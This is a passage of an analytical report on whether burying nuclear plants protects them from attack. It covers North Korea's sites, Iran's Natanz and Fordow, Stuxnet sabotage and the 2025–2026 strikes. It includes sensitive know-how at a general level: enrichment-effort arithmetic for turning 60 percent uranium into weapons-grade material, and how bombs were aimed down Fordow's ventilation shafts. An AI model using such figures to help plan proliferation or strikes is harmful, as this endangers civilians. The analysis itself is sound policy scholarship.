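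The evidence for a new plant at Yongbyon is stronger. Construction began in December 2024, and the exterior was complete by May 2025. Kim Jong Un visited an enrichment plant in June 2026, and state media published photographs. The IAEA matched them to satellite images taken during construction of the Yongbyon building, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*. The photographs show centrifuges on two floors, and the building could hold up to 28 cascades.

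Published lists of North Korea's enrichment sites disagree about those other than Yongbyon and Kangson. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) names Kusong as a third site. Daily NK, a news outlet that specialises in North Korea, lists Pakchon and Pyongsong. A South Korean minister claimed in 2025 that the North was running four enrichment plants, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). Daily NK also reports a belief that the main enrichment plants and stores of bomb material are underground, but the two plants with the best evidence are not.

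| Site | Known or suspected use | Underground? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yongbyon reactor and reprocessing plant | Plutonium | No | Inspections and satellite images |
| Yongbyon enrichment plants | Enriched uranium | No, as far as outsiders know | Visit in 2010, satellite images, state photographs |
| Kangson | Enriched uranium | No, as far as outsiders know | Satellite images and state photographs |
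| Kusong, Pakchon, Pyongsong | Suspected enrichment | Unconfirmed | Press reports that name different sites |
| Kumchang-ri | No nuclear plant found | Yes | American visits in 1999 and 2000 |
| Punggye-ri | Nuclear tests | Yes | Test record and satellite images |
| Stores of warheads and bomb material | Storage | Assumed | No public confirmation |

Outsiders have confirmed both tunnels and production plants in North Korea, but no production plant inside a tunnel. A well-hidden underground plant would also be missing from the record, though Kumchang-ri is a reason to be careful about guessing that one exists.

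### What tunnels add once a state has the bomb

An attacker can count a strike on a state without nuclear weapons as a success if it delays the state's weapons program by a few years. If the state already has nuclear weapons, the attacker also risks retaliation with any warheads that survive. Tunnels make each warhead harder to find and destroy, and spreading the warheads out means the attacker has to succeed in more places.

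Suppose a state has 30 warheads in separate places, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of destroying them all is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent. If tunnels reduce the chance for each warhead to 80 percent, the chance of destroying them all falls to about 0.1 percent. To be 95 percent sure of destroying all 30, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.8 percent against each.

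The number of storage sites matters more than the number of warheads. If North Korea kept all 30 warheads at five sites, an attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each site would have a 77 percent chance of destroying all five. These probabilities are hypothetical, and the outcomes would not be independent in practice, because an attacker that misunderstood how North Korea hides its warheads could miss many of them at once.

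Tunnels that shelter warheads could protect a plant elsewhere that has no rock over it. Bombers can still destroy the reactor at Yongbyon, but an American president would have to expect some warheads to survive the attack. North Korea's mobile missiles could provide similar protection without tunnels if the attacker lost track of them.

North Korea's artillery near Seoul is a threat even without nuclear warheads, and it was in place before the country had the bomb and before most of its known nuclear tunnels existed. In November 1993, American intelligence agencies reportedly thought it more likely than not that North Korea had already built one or two nuclear weapons. But Perry and Carter explain the danger of a strike chiefly by describing a conventional attack on the South, though they also worried about chemical weapons.

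The 1994 crisis is close to a test of whether the threat of retaliation could protect North Korea without tunnels. The reactor was exposed and the United States could destroy it, but fear of a conventional war was enough to make Perry try diplomacy first. Nuclear weapons and hidden warheads have since made the worst outcome far worse. But the United States was already holding back before North Korea had them, so its later restraint is weak evidence of how much protection either added. The test is also incomplete, because the Agreed Framework ended the crisis before Clinton had to choose between a strike and a North Korean bomb.

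### The limited strike debated in 2017

In November 2017 North Korea tested a missile that could probably travel more than 13,000 kilometres, far enough to reach anywhere in the continental United States. President Trump had vowed to stop North Korea from gaining that ability. One idea under discussion was a small strike, which journalists called a "bloody nose". It would punish North Korea or show American resolve without trying to destroy the whole arsenal.

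The idea of a limited strike in 2017 depended on Kim Jong Un deciding not to respond, because a larger war would destroy his government. Ashton Carter had made much the same argument about striking Yongbyon. But that strike would have destroyed North Korea's known plutonium plants, while a limited strike in 2017 would have left a nuclear-armed opponent with most of its weapons.

Perry agreed that the North Korean government cared above all about its own survival, but in his April 2017 interview he predicted "with high confidence" that it would respond to a strike with a conventional attack on the South. American and South Korean troops would fight back, and if the North Korean government saw that it was losing, it might use nuclear weapons because it had nothing left to save.

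Whether Kim would retaliate against a limited strike depended largely on whether he recognised it as limited. The Cato Institute's *Avoiding Korean Calamity* warned that he could take it for the start of an attempt to overthrow him. If he also expected to lose his weapons, he might use them while he still could. Well-hidden warheads would reduce that pressure because he could wait. Tunnels could therefore discourage an attempt to disarm North Korea but make a small strike somewhat more tempting, since an American president who understood this might be less afraid to order one.

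Trump did not order a strike. He turned to talks with Kim, which collapsed in 2019.

### Building in the open after the attacks on Iran

After the United States bombed Iran's buried plants in June 2025, commentators asked whether it could do the same to North Korea. Daily NK's analysis concluded that precision weapons could disable the reactor, reprocessing plant and power supply at Yongbyon, and that the GBU-57 bomb could probably destroy many underground sites. But it judged that no single strike could eliminate a scattered and partly hidden programme and that North Korea might retaliate with nuclear weapons, and it called an attack a last resort.

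The Washington Examiner's *History lesson* makes the comparison with 1994 and notes that the United States had not yet developed the GBU-57. That bomb is useful against deep tunnels, but the planners of 1994 didn't need it for Yongbyon. A heavier bomb also would not have removed Perry's main worry, which was how North Korea would retaliate against the South.

North Korea has kept building nuclear facilities above ground. In April 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, estimated its arsenal at a few dozen warheads and described a "very serious" increase in its ability to make more, according to The Straits Times' *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity*. That September, more than a year after the attacks on Iran, work began on another extension to the older enrichment plant at Yongbyon. The exterior was complete by late October.

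North Korea probably does not rely mainly on rock to protect its centrifuges, since it put new ones in a building that satellites can photograph and then published pictures of the inside. Its leaders may trust their weapons and artillery to prevent an attack. They may also want more enriched uranium quickly, or have other plants underground to fall back on. When Grossi reported the extension on 18 November 2026, Trump, who had threatened in July to take out Pickaxe Mountain, was publicly seeking a meeting with Kim.

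## What did burial do for Natanz and Fordow before 2025?

Iran buried its enrichment plants without having nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it offers a better test of what burial does than North Korea does. The test is imperfect because Iran could retaliate with missiles or through Hezbollah, the armed group it supports in Lebanon. But Natanz and Fordow both enriched uranium at very different depths, and Israel and the United States spent years debating whether to bomb them.

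### A shallow plant and a deep one

When an Iranian opposition group exposed Natanz in 2002, satellite photographs showed builders covering two enormous halls. Star-Bulletin's *Iran is shielding nuclear efforts in tunnel mazes* (2010) puts the cover at roughly 30 feet (9 metres) of rock, earth and concrete. Other estimates run from 8 to 23 metres. Iran planned to put about 50,000 centrifuges in the halls and roughly 1,000 more in a pilot plant on the surface. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) reports that Iran had installed 8,692 centrifuges underground by November 2009 and that fewer than half of them were enriching uranium.

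Fordow is about 80 to 90 metres underground, inside a mountain near Qom. On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the American, French and British leaders announced that Iran had been building it secretly for several years, according to the White House's *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009). Inspectors who visited in October found pipes and mounting pads for about 3,000 centrifuges, but no centrifuges.

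Secrecy had protected Fordow for a while. The opposition group had named an underground complex near Qom in 2005, but few people paid attention, and the IAEA could not demand entry to a military base without strong evidence. American analysts became confident that the site was an enrichment plant only in spring 2009, according to Global Issues' *Iran Uses Fear of Covert Nuclear Sites to Deter Attack* (2010).

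Iran said it started building Fordow in the second half of 2007. Satellite images in the Institute for Science and International Security's *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* suggest that construction began between June 2006 and June 2007, possibly in an existing tunnel. The IAEA held that Iran had broken its reporting obligations even if Iran's date was right.

Iran described Fordow as a contingency plant that would keep enrichment going if someone bombed Natanz. Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, replied that a peaceful plant had no need to be so deep or so secret. Crail reported in *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* that President Obama called Fordow's "size and configuration" inconsistent with a peaceful programme.

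Fordow's size also made Iran's explanation less plausible. Its 3,000 centrifuges would have been only 6 percent of the number planned for Natanz. FAS's *The Revelation of Fordow+10* describes a technical analysis that found the plant too small to serve as a useful backup or to deter an attack on Natanz. The analysis also found that Fordow alone was unsuited to commercial fuel production or a weapons programme, so the analysts expected Iran to build more plants like it.

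### Did Iran have Osirak in mind?

Iranian officials said openly that they were burying plants to protect them. In August 2007 Gholam Reza Jalali, the head of Iran's Passive Defence Organisation, revealed that the organisation's plans included a nuclear installation under IAEA monitoring. This was two weeks before Israel bombed al-Kibar, so that raid cannot have prompted the policy. After Fordow became public, Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said the mountain site would "reduce the cost of active defense system", meaning air defences (PBS, 2009).

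The evidence that Osirak in particular shaped these choices is weaker. Raas and Long (2006), in *Osirak Redux?*, thought it apparent that Iran had learned from the raid, but they inferred this from the programme's size, concealment and spread across the country. Iran's 2009 letter to the IAEA mentions threats against Natanz but does not mention Osirak.

Iran had also come under attack itself during its war with Iraq in the 1980s, when Iraqi missiles hit Tehran and other cities and Iraqi aircraft bombed Bushehr. Digging shelters and tunnels became a patriotic duty during that war. The officials who planned Natanz must have known about Israel's raid, but Iran's wartime experience alone could have led them to bury the plant.

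### How burial changed the odds

To destroy a buried plant, an attacker needs bombs that can reach it and intelligence about what is underground. Dolzikova and Bronk explain in *The Challenges Involved in Military Strikes Against Iran’s Nuclear Programme* that a bomb able to pass through tens of metres of packed earth may get through only a few metres of ordinary concrete. Long passages and blast doors can also confine an explosion to one part of a plant.

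Raas and Long, then doctoral students at MIT, made the best-known public assessment of whether Israel could overcome these difficulties. They took the Osirak raid as a template and chose three targets that Iran would need for a bomb: the uranium conversion plant at Isfahan, the enrichment plant at Natanz, and the heavy-water plant and unfinished reactor at Arak. They estimated how many bombs and aircraft Israel would need for each target. They then asked how many of those aircraft Iran would have to stop for the attack to fail.

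Raas and Long assumed a force of 25 F-15I and 25 F-16I aircraft, compared with the eight bombers Israel had sent to Osirak. To make the attack on Isfahan or Arak fail, Iran would have had to stop about 40 percent of the aircraft sent there, which they considered almost unimaginable. At the buried Natanz site, on a cautious assumption about what each F-15I could carry, stopping two of the 25 might be enough. Burial thus made the attack much more vulnerable to ordinary mishaps, such as mechanical failures.

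In the journal version, Raas and Long (2007) concluded that Israel could attack with at least as much confidence as it had in 1981. They thought finding the sites would be a bigger obstacle than penetrating them. But *Israel's Survival Instincts* (2008), an article in an American military journal, points to "substantial shortcomings" in Israel's ability to threaten such a large and scattered programme.

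Fordow was not on the list of targets because it was still secret. In late 2011 Long revisited the question in *Can They?*, published in Tablet. He still thought an attack could succeed, but his answer for Fordow depended on assumptions about repeated hits on deep rock that, to his knowledge, nobody had tested. An attack on Fordow would also use all the F-15Is, leaving only lighter bombs for Natanz.

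| Target | Cover | Long's view of an Israeli strike in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Isfahan conversion plant and Arak | None | Over 90 percent chance of success in the original study |
| Natanz, main plant | About 8 to 23 metres | About 45 percent in the original study |
| Fordow | Reportedly 90 metres | Plausible if untested assumptions held |

Later analysts were more doubtful about Fordow. CSIS's *Options for Targeting Iran's Fordow Nuclear Facility*, written in June 2025, concludes that Israel's bombs could damage entrances and ventilation but could not reach the plant. Analysts at King's College London agreed. Dolzikova and Bronk thought even the American GBU-57 would probably need several hits on the same point.

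The gap between 90 and 45 percent is the clearest measure of what moderate burial did for Natanz, although it comes from a model rather than a raid. Iran's programme also differed from Iraq's in ways unrelated to burial. Iran could enrich uranium with fewer than 1,000 centrifuges, so Raas and Long estimated that an attacker would have to destroy over 98 percent of a full plant at Natanz. Eisenstadt (2025), in *Attacking Iran’s Nuclear Program*, estimates that replacing a bombed reactor, or finding another route to a bomb, could take at least five to seven years. Iran might rebuild a significant enrichment capability in one or two years, because a small secret plant needs only a few hundred advanced centrifuges.

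The exposed conversion plant at Isfahan also became a less useful target, because destroying it alone would no longer have left Iran without uranium to enrich. By late 2009 the plant had produced gas containing 366 tonnes of uranium. Natanz had used gas containing only about 7 tonnes in the previous year, and at that rate the supply would have lasted about 50 years.

### Sabotage instead of bombs

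In 2008, according to The New York Times, Israel asked President George W. Bush for heavier bunker-busting bombs and permission to fly over Iraq, which American forces then controlled. Bush agreed to neither, but told the Israelis that he had authorised new covert action against Iran's programme. The covert campaign was therefore partly a substitute for an air raid.

The best-known weapon used against Natanz was Stuxnet, malware generally attributed to the United States and Israel. It took over the plant's industrial controllers and changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Centrifuge rotors spin so fast that the wrong change in speed can break them. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, roughly one in nine of those installed in November 2009.

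That figure is uncertain because Iran's early centrifuges often broke down on their own. The resulting delay is even harder to measure. The New York Times reported in 2012 that officials in the Obama administration put it at 18 months to two years. Sceptics answered that Iran soon replaced the machines and that its output of enriched uranium kept rising. The rising output makes a two-year delay to the whole programme hard to believe, though it doesn't refute the officials' estimate, since Iran might have expanded faster without the damage.

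A decade later, in July 2020, an explosion and fire wrecked an above-ground workshop at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. Iran called it sabotage, and Israel did not claim responsibility. Iran announced that it would build a replacement in the mountains, at the site now known as Pickaxe Mountain.

In April 2021 another explosion cut the power to the underground halls. A sudden power failure can ruin many centrifuges. The roof made Natanz difficult to bomb but did not protect its power supply. Iran responded within days by enriching uranium to 60 percent for the first time.

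Iran also moved more equipment underground. Eisenstadt lists an underground centrifuge factory at Isfahan that previously operated at Karaj, near Tehran, where saboteurs attacked a workshop in June 2021. Covert attacks let Israel and the United States slow the programme without starting a war, but they also gave Iran new reasons to build underground.

Israel and the United States also considered ways to disable Fordow without an airstrike. Israeli officials briefed the Obama administration on a proposal to fly commandos to the site, fight their way in and blow it up, according to CSIS. The New York Times reported in 2016 that American intelligence agencies had planned to disable the plant with malware. A government that believed these plans would work had less reason to rush to bomb the plant before Iran finished it.

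### How close Israel came

In December 2009 the Israeli defence minister, Ehud Barak, told parliament that the Fordow plant, near Qom, was in "bunkers that cannot be destroyed through a conventional attack". He still pressed for an attack on Iran over the next three years. He and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu argued that Israel had to act before Fordow put the programme in a "zone of immunity" from attack.

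In recordings broadcast on Israeli television in 2015 and reported by The Times of Israel, Barak described why Israel had not attacked. He said that in 2010 the chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, would not confirm that the military was ready. In 2011 Ashkenazi's successor did confirm it, but two senior ministers, Moshe Ya'alon and Yuval Steinitz, had doubts and the plan lost its majority. In 2012 the proposed date clashed with a large joint exercise with American forces.

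The military's hesitation in 2010 may have been about depth, but it could equally have been about range, refuelling or intelligence. The obstacles Barak described for the next two years were political. His account is self-serving, since it places the responsibility on colleagues, but it does not support the idea that ministers accepted the case for a strike and then found that Fordow made one impossible.

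Some of the threats may also have been meant to influence the United States. According to *Restraining an Ally* (2018), Israel feared becoming dependent on the United States as Iran hardened its programme, so it led Washington to infer that an Israeli attack could be imminent, partly to gain leverage. Israel may have been bluffing, or it may have been willing to attack and also known that the threat was useful. Either way, Barak had good reason to emphasise that time for an attack was running out.

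American officials took the possibility of an Israeli attack seriously. Matthew Kroenig, who worked on Iran policy at the Pentagon until July 2011, understood that Washington had asked Israel not to attack and to give notice if it did. Israel refused both requests, he said in Longreads' *Inside Israel’s attempts to slow Iran’s nuclear capabilities*. In December 2011, Defence Secretary Leon Panetta publicly urged Israel to work with the United States, according to Shalom (2011), in *Israeli-American Strategic Coordination regarding an Israeli Operation against Iran*.

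The Obama administration also strengthened its ties with the Israeli security establishment, which opposed an Israeli-led strike more and more openly, according to Majalla's *Obama and the Persian Dilemma*. *Why Netanyahu Backed Down* (Allison and Feldman, 2012) likewise stresses contacts between the two countries' security elites as a way to keep the countries aligned when their leaders disagreed.

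Fordow began enriching uranium around the start of 2012. That September Netanyahu drew a new "red line" at the United Nations, based on how much uranium Iran had enriched to 20 percent. Israel let its earlier deadline, which was tied to Fordow, pass without attacking.

### Why Washington held back

American leaders had better weapons to use against the same two plants. In 2004 a Pentagon advisory board recommended a much larger bomb for attacking deep tunnels. This led to the GBU-57, which the military first tested in 2007, two years before Fordow became public. Officials denied having a particular target in mind, but the Washington Institute says the United States long had plans to use the bomb against Fordow.

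Gates gave a different reason for restraint. He said that bombing would delay Iran by only one to three years and drive the programme further underground, so he doubted that even a successful strike would be worth the consequences. Burial mattered to his argument chiefly as something Iran could do after an attack.

The Obama administration also accepted its intelligence agencies' view that Iran had not decided to build a bomb. A strike might have persuaded Iran to build one. That risk had a precedent in Iraq after the attack on Osirak, and it would have existed even if Natanz had not been buried. Officials also worried that an Israeli attack would draw the United States into a war.

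Until American troops left Iraq in December 2011, Washington had some control over Israel's decision on whether to attack. The most direct route crossed Iraq, and Raas and Long thought Israeli aircraft could hardly fly over it without the Americans noticing. The withdrawal removed that obstacle, but at about the same time Fordow opened and one of Israel's targets became much harder to destroy.

### The agreement of 2015 and its end

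In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Under the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran could keep enriching uranium at Natanz, but only to 3.67 percent and with no more than 5,060 centrifuges. At Fordow it had to stop enriching uranium and keep out all nuclear material for 15 years. Iran removed about two-thirds of the centrifuges there and agreed to turn the plant into a research centre.

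The negotiators thus left Iran's enrichment in the plant that was easier to bomb. In Fearon's theory, a state can likewise make its promises more credible by staying vulnerable. If Iran broke the deal, its working centrifuges would be under metres of cover rather than under a mountain. Inspections mattered more from day to day, but moving enrichment out of Fordow strengthened the military threat behind them.

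President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018. Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in November 2019, and later used advanced IR-6 centrifuges there to make 60 percent enriched uranium. In 2023 inspectors detected uranium particles enriched to 83.7 percent, close to weapons grade. By June 2025 Iran had about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which King's College London describes as enough for about ten warheads if enriched further.

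While the limits held after 2015, a strike would have destroyed a working agreement to stop a programme that Iran had already cut back. The lack of attacks in those years is therefore poor evidence that burial protected the plants. After 2019 the programme grew more dangerous and moved back under the mountain, yet no one openly attacked the enrichment plants for more than five years.

Some of the other restraints on an attack weakened before anyone bombed the buried sites. In 2024 Israel destroyed much of Hezbollah's missile arsenal and, in two strikes on Iran, hit radars of its best air defence batteries. Eisenstadt judged that by March 2025 Iran was more vulnerable to attack than at any time in recent years. Fordow was as deep as before, but Iran was less able to retaliate or to protect the airspace above it.

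### Did Fordow deter an attack, hasten one or change who would make it?

Israel knew about Natanz for seven years before the world learned of Fordow. During that time, by Raas and Long's estimate, it had a fair chance of destroying Natanz and a very good chance of destroying the exposed plant at Isfahan, but it bombed neither. Fordow cannot explain why Israel held back in those years, and whatever did also kept it from bombing Isfahan, which was not buried.

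Fordow probably made an Israeli strike less attractive after 2009. An attack that destroyed Natanz but left 3,000 working centrifuges under a mountain would have gained less time, and CNAS (2012) argued that a strike would be riskier and less effective than the Osirak raid. But no public record shows that Israel's cabinet was ready to bomb Iran and stopped because of Fordow.

Fordow's burial under a mountain made Israeli leaders feel hurried. Barak and Netanyahu named the deadline one would expect from a closing-window argument, and by Barak's account they wanted to act on it. Israel might have struck in 2011 if two ministers had not changed their minds. But the early threats did not lead to an early attack, so Fordow at most brought a strike closer for a time.

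Burial's best-supported effect was to shift the task of attacking Fordow from Israel to the United States. Experts saw this within months of the site's discovery. Raymond Tanter, a former White House official, told Star-Bulletin that American technology could still reach Iran's tunnels, but that the tunnels made "Israel's options more problematic". Israel could attempt an attack on Natanz by itself, but at Fordow its realistic choices were an untested bombing plan, a commando raid, covert sabotage or relying on an American president to send B-2 bombers, the only aircraft that carried the GBU-57.

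That protected Iran even if the mountain could not stop every bomb. A decisive strike on Fordow now needed the approval of the United States, which had more to lose than Israel from another war in the Middle East and less to fear from an Iranian bomb. The protection would last only as long as the United States remained reluctant to attack. In June 2025, according to reports cited in JINSA's *Does Israel Need to Strike Fordow?*, Israel asked the United States to join its campaign specifically to bomb the plant, and this time the president agreed.

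## What happened when the buried sites in Iran were attacked?

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined nine days later. The fighting stopped on 24 June, but the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and started a much longer war. Before June 2025, nobody had bombed a working enrichment plant deep inside a mountain, so predictions about Fordow rested on calculations and weapons tests. The attacks apparently wrecked most of Iran's known centrifuges. Its most highly enriched uranium probably survived, and inspectors cannot account for it.

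### Why the attack came in June 2025

Fordow was as deep in 2025 as it had been in 2012, when Israel let its earlier deadline pass, so its depth cannot explain the timing of the attack. One change was that Israel had weakened Iran in 2024 by attacking Hezbollah and Iranian air defences. That December Iran also lost an ally when rebels overthrew Assad in Syria. Netanyahu later said that in November 2024, soon after Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, he had ordered preparations for an attack on Iran.

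Meanwhile Iran was making highly enriched uranium faster. In November 2024, after Western governments had sponsored a resolution against it at the IAEA, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly output of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* The IAEA estimates that its stock of this material grew from about 409 kilograms in mid-May 2025 to 440.9 kilograms by 13 June. American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a weapon, so Israel was acting against a future danger. It attacked on 13 June, two days before Iranian and American negotiators were due to meet again.

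On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel attacked the next day. By Netanyahu's account, Israel had already been preparing the attack for seven months, which suggests that the new plant was not the trigger.

Israel still needed the United States to strike Fordow. By the time the American B-2s arrived, Israeli aircraft had spent nine days destroying air defences and missile launchers, which made the American mission much safer. A buried plant can stop deterring an attacker once the attacker expects small losses, even if the rock above the plant is as thick as before. Iran answered the American strike by firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar. The missiles killed nobody, and a ceasefire began the next day.

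### How the bombs got through

The attacks on Natanz come close to a direct test of whether burial protects a facility. After the first day, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that Israel had destroyed the pilot plant on the surface. The IAEA saw no sign of a direct hit on the underground halls, but Israel had also destroyed the site's power supply and backup generators, and the loss of power might have ruined the centrifuges below. Days later the agency reported signs that bombs had reached the halls. On 22 June the United States reportedly dropped two GBU-57s on them.

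The B-2s reportedly dropped 12 of their 14 GBU-57s on Fordow. The plant lay deeper than the bomb could penetrate, so the planners targeted the ventilation shafts. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained the method at a Pentagon briefing on 26 June. The crews aimed six bombs at each of two shafts, which Iran had covered with concrete shortly before the attack. The first bomb was to break the cover, the next four were to fall down the open shaft and explode inside the plant, and the sixth was a spare.

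A working underground plant needs air shafts, so it can be less protected than its depth suggests. But an attacker has to know where the shafts lead. Croucher (2026) reports in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt* that Fordow's attackers could draw on more than 15 years of study, including the work of two Defense Department specialists who had watched Iran dig the site. Israeli agents had also obtained plans of Fordow from Iran's nuclear archive in 2018 (Israel Hayom, 2026).

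At Isfahan, the third American target, the United States used cruise missiles instead of heavy GBU-57 bombs. CNN reported that Caine had told senators in a closed briefing that the tunnels there were probably too deep for the GBU-57 to be effective. If the report is accurate, it is unusually direct evidence that depth changed an attacker's plan, although the United States still attacked the site.

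### A second war

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. The United States and Israel attacked two days after the second meeting. By the eighteenth day they had struck more than 7,800 targets, according to American military figures reported by the local radio station WHMI. Nuclear sites were a small part of the campaign.

| Site | June 2025 | February to April 2026 |
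|---|---|---|
| Natanz, underground plant | Israeli and American bombing | Damage to entrance buildings |
| Natanz, pilot plant | Surface part destroyed | No separate report |
| Fordow | American bombing | No attack in the IAEA's account |
| Isfahan | Israeli and American attacks, including on tunnel entrances | No attack in the IAEA's account |
| Khondab, near Arak | Reactor and heavy-water plant damaged | Severe damage to the heavy-water plant |
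| Karaj centrifuge workshop | Attacked | Attacked again |
| Ardakan uranium ore processing plant | No attack reported | Attacked |
| Bushehr power station | Not attacked | Damage about 350 metres from the reactor |
| Pickaxe Mountain | Not attacked | Not attacked |

Most of the details for 2026 come from the IAEA's report that June, which relies on satellite photographs and on what Iran told the agency. The entries for Ardakan and Karaj come from a companion report, as summarised in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026). Bushehr was the most dangerous place on the list to bomb because its reactor had been running for years and contained fission products, which Begin had wanted to avoid releasing at Osirak.

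An attacker can also target the entrances to a buried plant, as at Natanz, where bombs had hit the buildings over the entrances by 3 March. Blocking the entrances can keep the owner from using or removing the equipment underground, at least until the tunnels are cleared, but it does not destroy the equipment.

In June 2026 the two governments signed a preliminary deal to end the war and began negotiating a permanent one, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). The deal did not last, and on 21 July Trump said that the United States was escalating its strikes. By late November the Americans were again refraining from strikes, and Iran's foreign minister said that Qatar and Pakistan were carrying proposals to Tehran. Iran refuses to discuss its nuclear programme until the war formally ends, according to the Savage Minds blog post *Iran's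 Nuclear Standoff*. It also wants the United States to lift its naval blockade, pay reparations and release frozen Iranian assets.

### How much damage did the June strikes do?

Trump announced that American strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment plants. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, leaked three days later, estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by a few months. The agency had previously been wrong about Kumchang-ri. Croucher traces how the official estimate changed after the leak.

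| Who | When | Estimate | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | June 2025 | A few months | Written within days of the attack |
| Pete Hegseth, defence secretary | June 2025 | Years | His department carried out the strike |
| Pentagon spokesman | July 2025 | One to two years | Same department, with no public evidence |
| Institute for Science and International Security | September 2025 | Nearly 22,000 centrifuges knocked out | No inspection, and no count of hidden machines |

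*June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (Iran International, 2025) reports the institute's count of centrifuges destroyed at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The count is more useful than a single estimate of how long the strikes delayed Iran's program because it identifies what Iran lost. The institute concluded that those plants had "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade output, but it could not go inside them to check. The IAEA has had no access since February 2021 to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, so no one outside Iran knows how many others it has.

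The estimates also differ partly because they cover different tasks. Rebuilding two industrial plants and filling them with centrifuges could easily take years, while setting up a small secret plant to finish enriching the uranium Iran already had might take months. Both estimates could therefore be right, and politicians could cite whichever supported their position.

Seventeen months after the June 2025 strikes, nobody had publicly shown that Iran was enriching uranium again. The Daily Wire, writing after the June 2026 deal had collapsed, reported little activity at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan. That fits the longer estimates better than the leaked one but does not confirm them. Iran may have delayed rebuilding for fear of another attack, and the second war then damaged some of the same sites again. Inspectors have also been unable to look for enrichment anywhere else.

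If the institute's count is roughly right, burial did not save the centrifuges, and Fordow's were little better protected than Natanz's despite the extra depth. But burial did make the attack much harder. Israeli aircraft destroyed the surface plant at Natanz on the first day with ordinary weapons, whereas the attack on Fordow required years of study, a dozen of the heaviest conventional bombs in the American arsenal and a president willing to use them.

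### The uranium

The centrifuges mattered because they could make bomb material, and by June 2025 they had already done most of that work. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. By the standard formula, making 25 kilograms of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium takes about 4,800 units if the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. Making the same amount from 60 percent uranium takes about 56 units and 44 kilograms of that material if the waste contains 20 percent. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent uranium would therefore be enough for about ten weapons, which agrees with the IAEA yardstick cited in a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail (2026).

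A single cascade of 170 advanced centrifuges, each doing about five units a year, could provide those 56 units in less than four weeks. Iran would still have to recover the uranium, run the cascade undetected, turn the gas into metal and build a working weapon. But 170 centrifuges are less than 1 percent of what the institute thinks Iran lost. The strikes could have destroyed nearly all of Iran's known enrichment capacity and still left it with most of the material for several bombs.

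Iran had prepared for an attack. On 9 June 2025, four days before the bombing started, satellites photographed 18 containers going into a tunnel at Isfahan, according to Particle News, which relayed an Associated Press report. When the attack began, Iran told the IAEA that it had already taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials.

The IAEA estimates that most of the highly enriched uranium is still at Isfahan. Particle News reports that the agency puts the amount of uranium enriched to 60 percent in the tunnels there at about 200 kilograms, which would be a little under half the stock. The Institute for Science and International Security says material may also be at Fordow, in a tunnel dug at Natanz in 2007, and at Pickaxe Mountain.

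The condition of the Isfahan tunnels is in dispute. In November 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security called the complex "heavily damaged". In early 2026 The Jerusalem Post reported that, according to diplomats, the strikes had hit an entrance but the complex seemed largely unharmed. Both accounts could fit the same condition, since satellite images show blocked entrances but not the rooms behind them. The IAEA and Western governments believe that most of the uranium is intact.

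Depth probably helped the uranium survive, if Caine did rule out the GBU-57 at Isfahan for the reason CNN reported. The uranium was also much easier to protect than a centrifuge hall because Iran could load it onto trucks. An American planner worried in 1994 that North Korean plutonium could likewise go anywhere once it left Yongbyon. Iran's uranium might have survived even in several shallow hiding places if the attackers did not know where they were. Removing it by force could require ground troops. The Jerusalem Post notes that foreign reports have discussed sending special forces to seize or dilute the material, but no government has announced such an operation.

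Bombing also made the uranium harder to track. The IAEA had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms before the attack and calculated the rest from the plants' past output, so it knew the size of the stock quite precisely. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law. In Cairo that September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on a procedure for new inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board demanded information about the uranium. In early February 2026 the agency saw regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels and asked to visit immediately, but Iran refused, citing the attacks.

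Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station in June 2026 but have not been allowed back into the bombed plants. In its November 2026 report, seen by Reuters, the IAEA called its lack of information "a matter of serious proliferation concern", according to Cyprus Mail. The agency asked Iran for gradual technical measures that would let inspectors return (The Times of Israel, *UN nuclear watchdog increasingly concerned about Iran enrichment plant, report says*, 2026).

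Iran insists that the agency must first condemn the attacks. Iran has also accused Grossi of passing information about its sites to the United States and Israel. That accusation is unproven, but a government that expects more bombing has an obvious reason to keep the location of its remaining uranium secret.

### The enrichment plant that nobody has inspected

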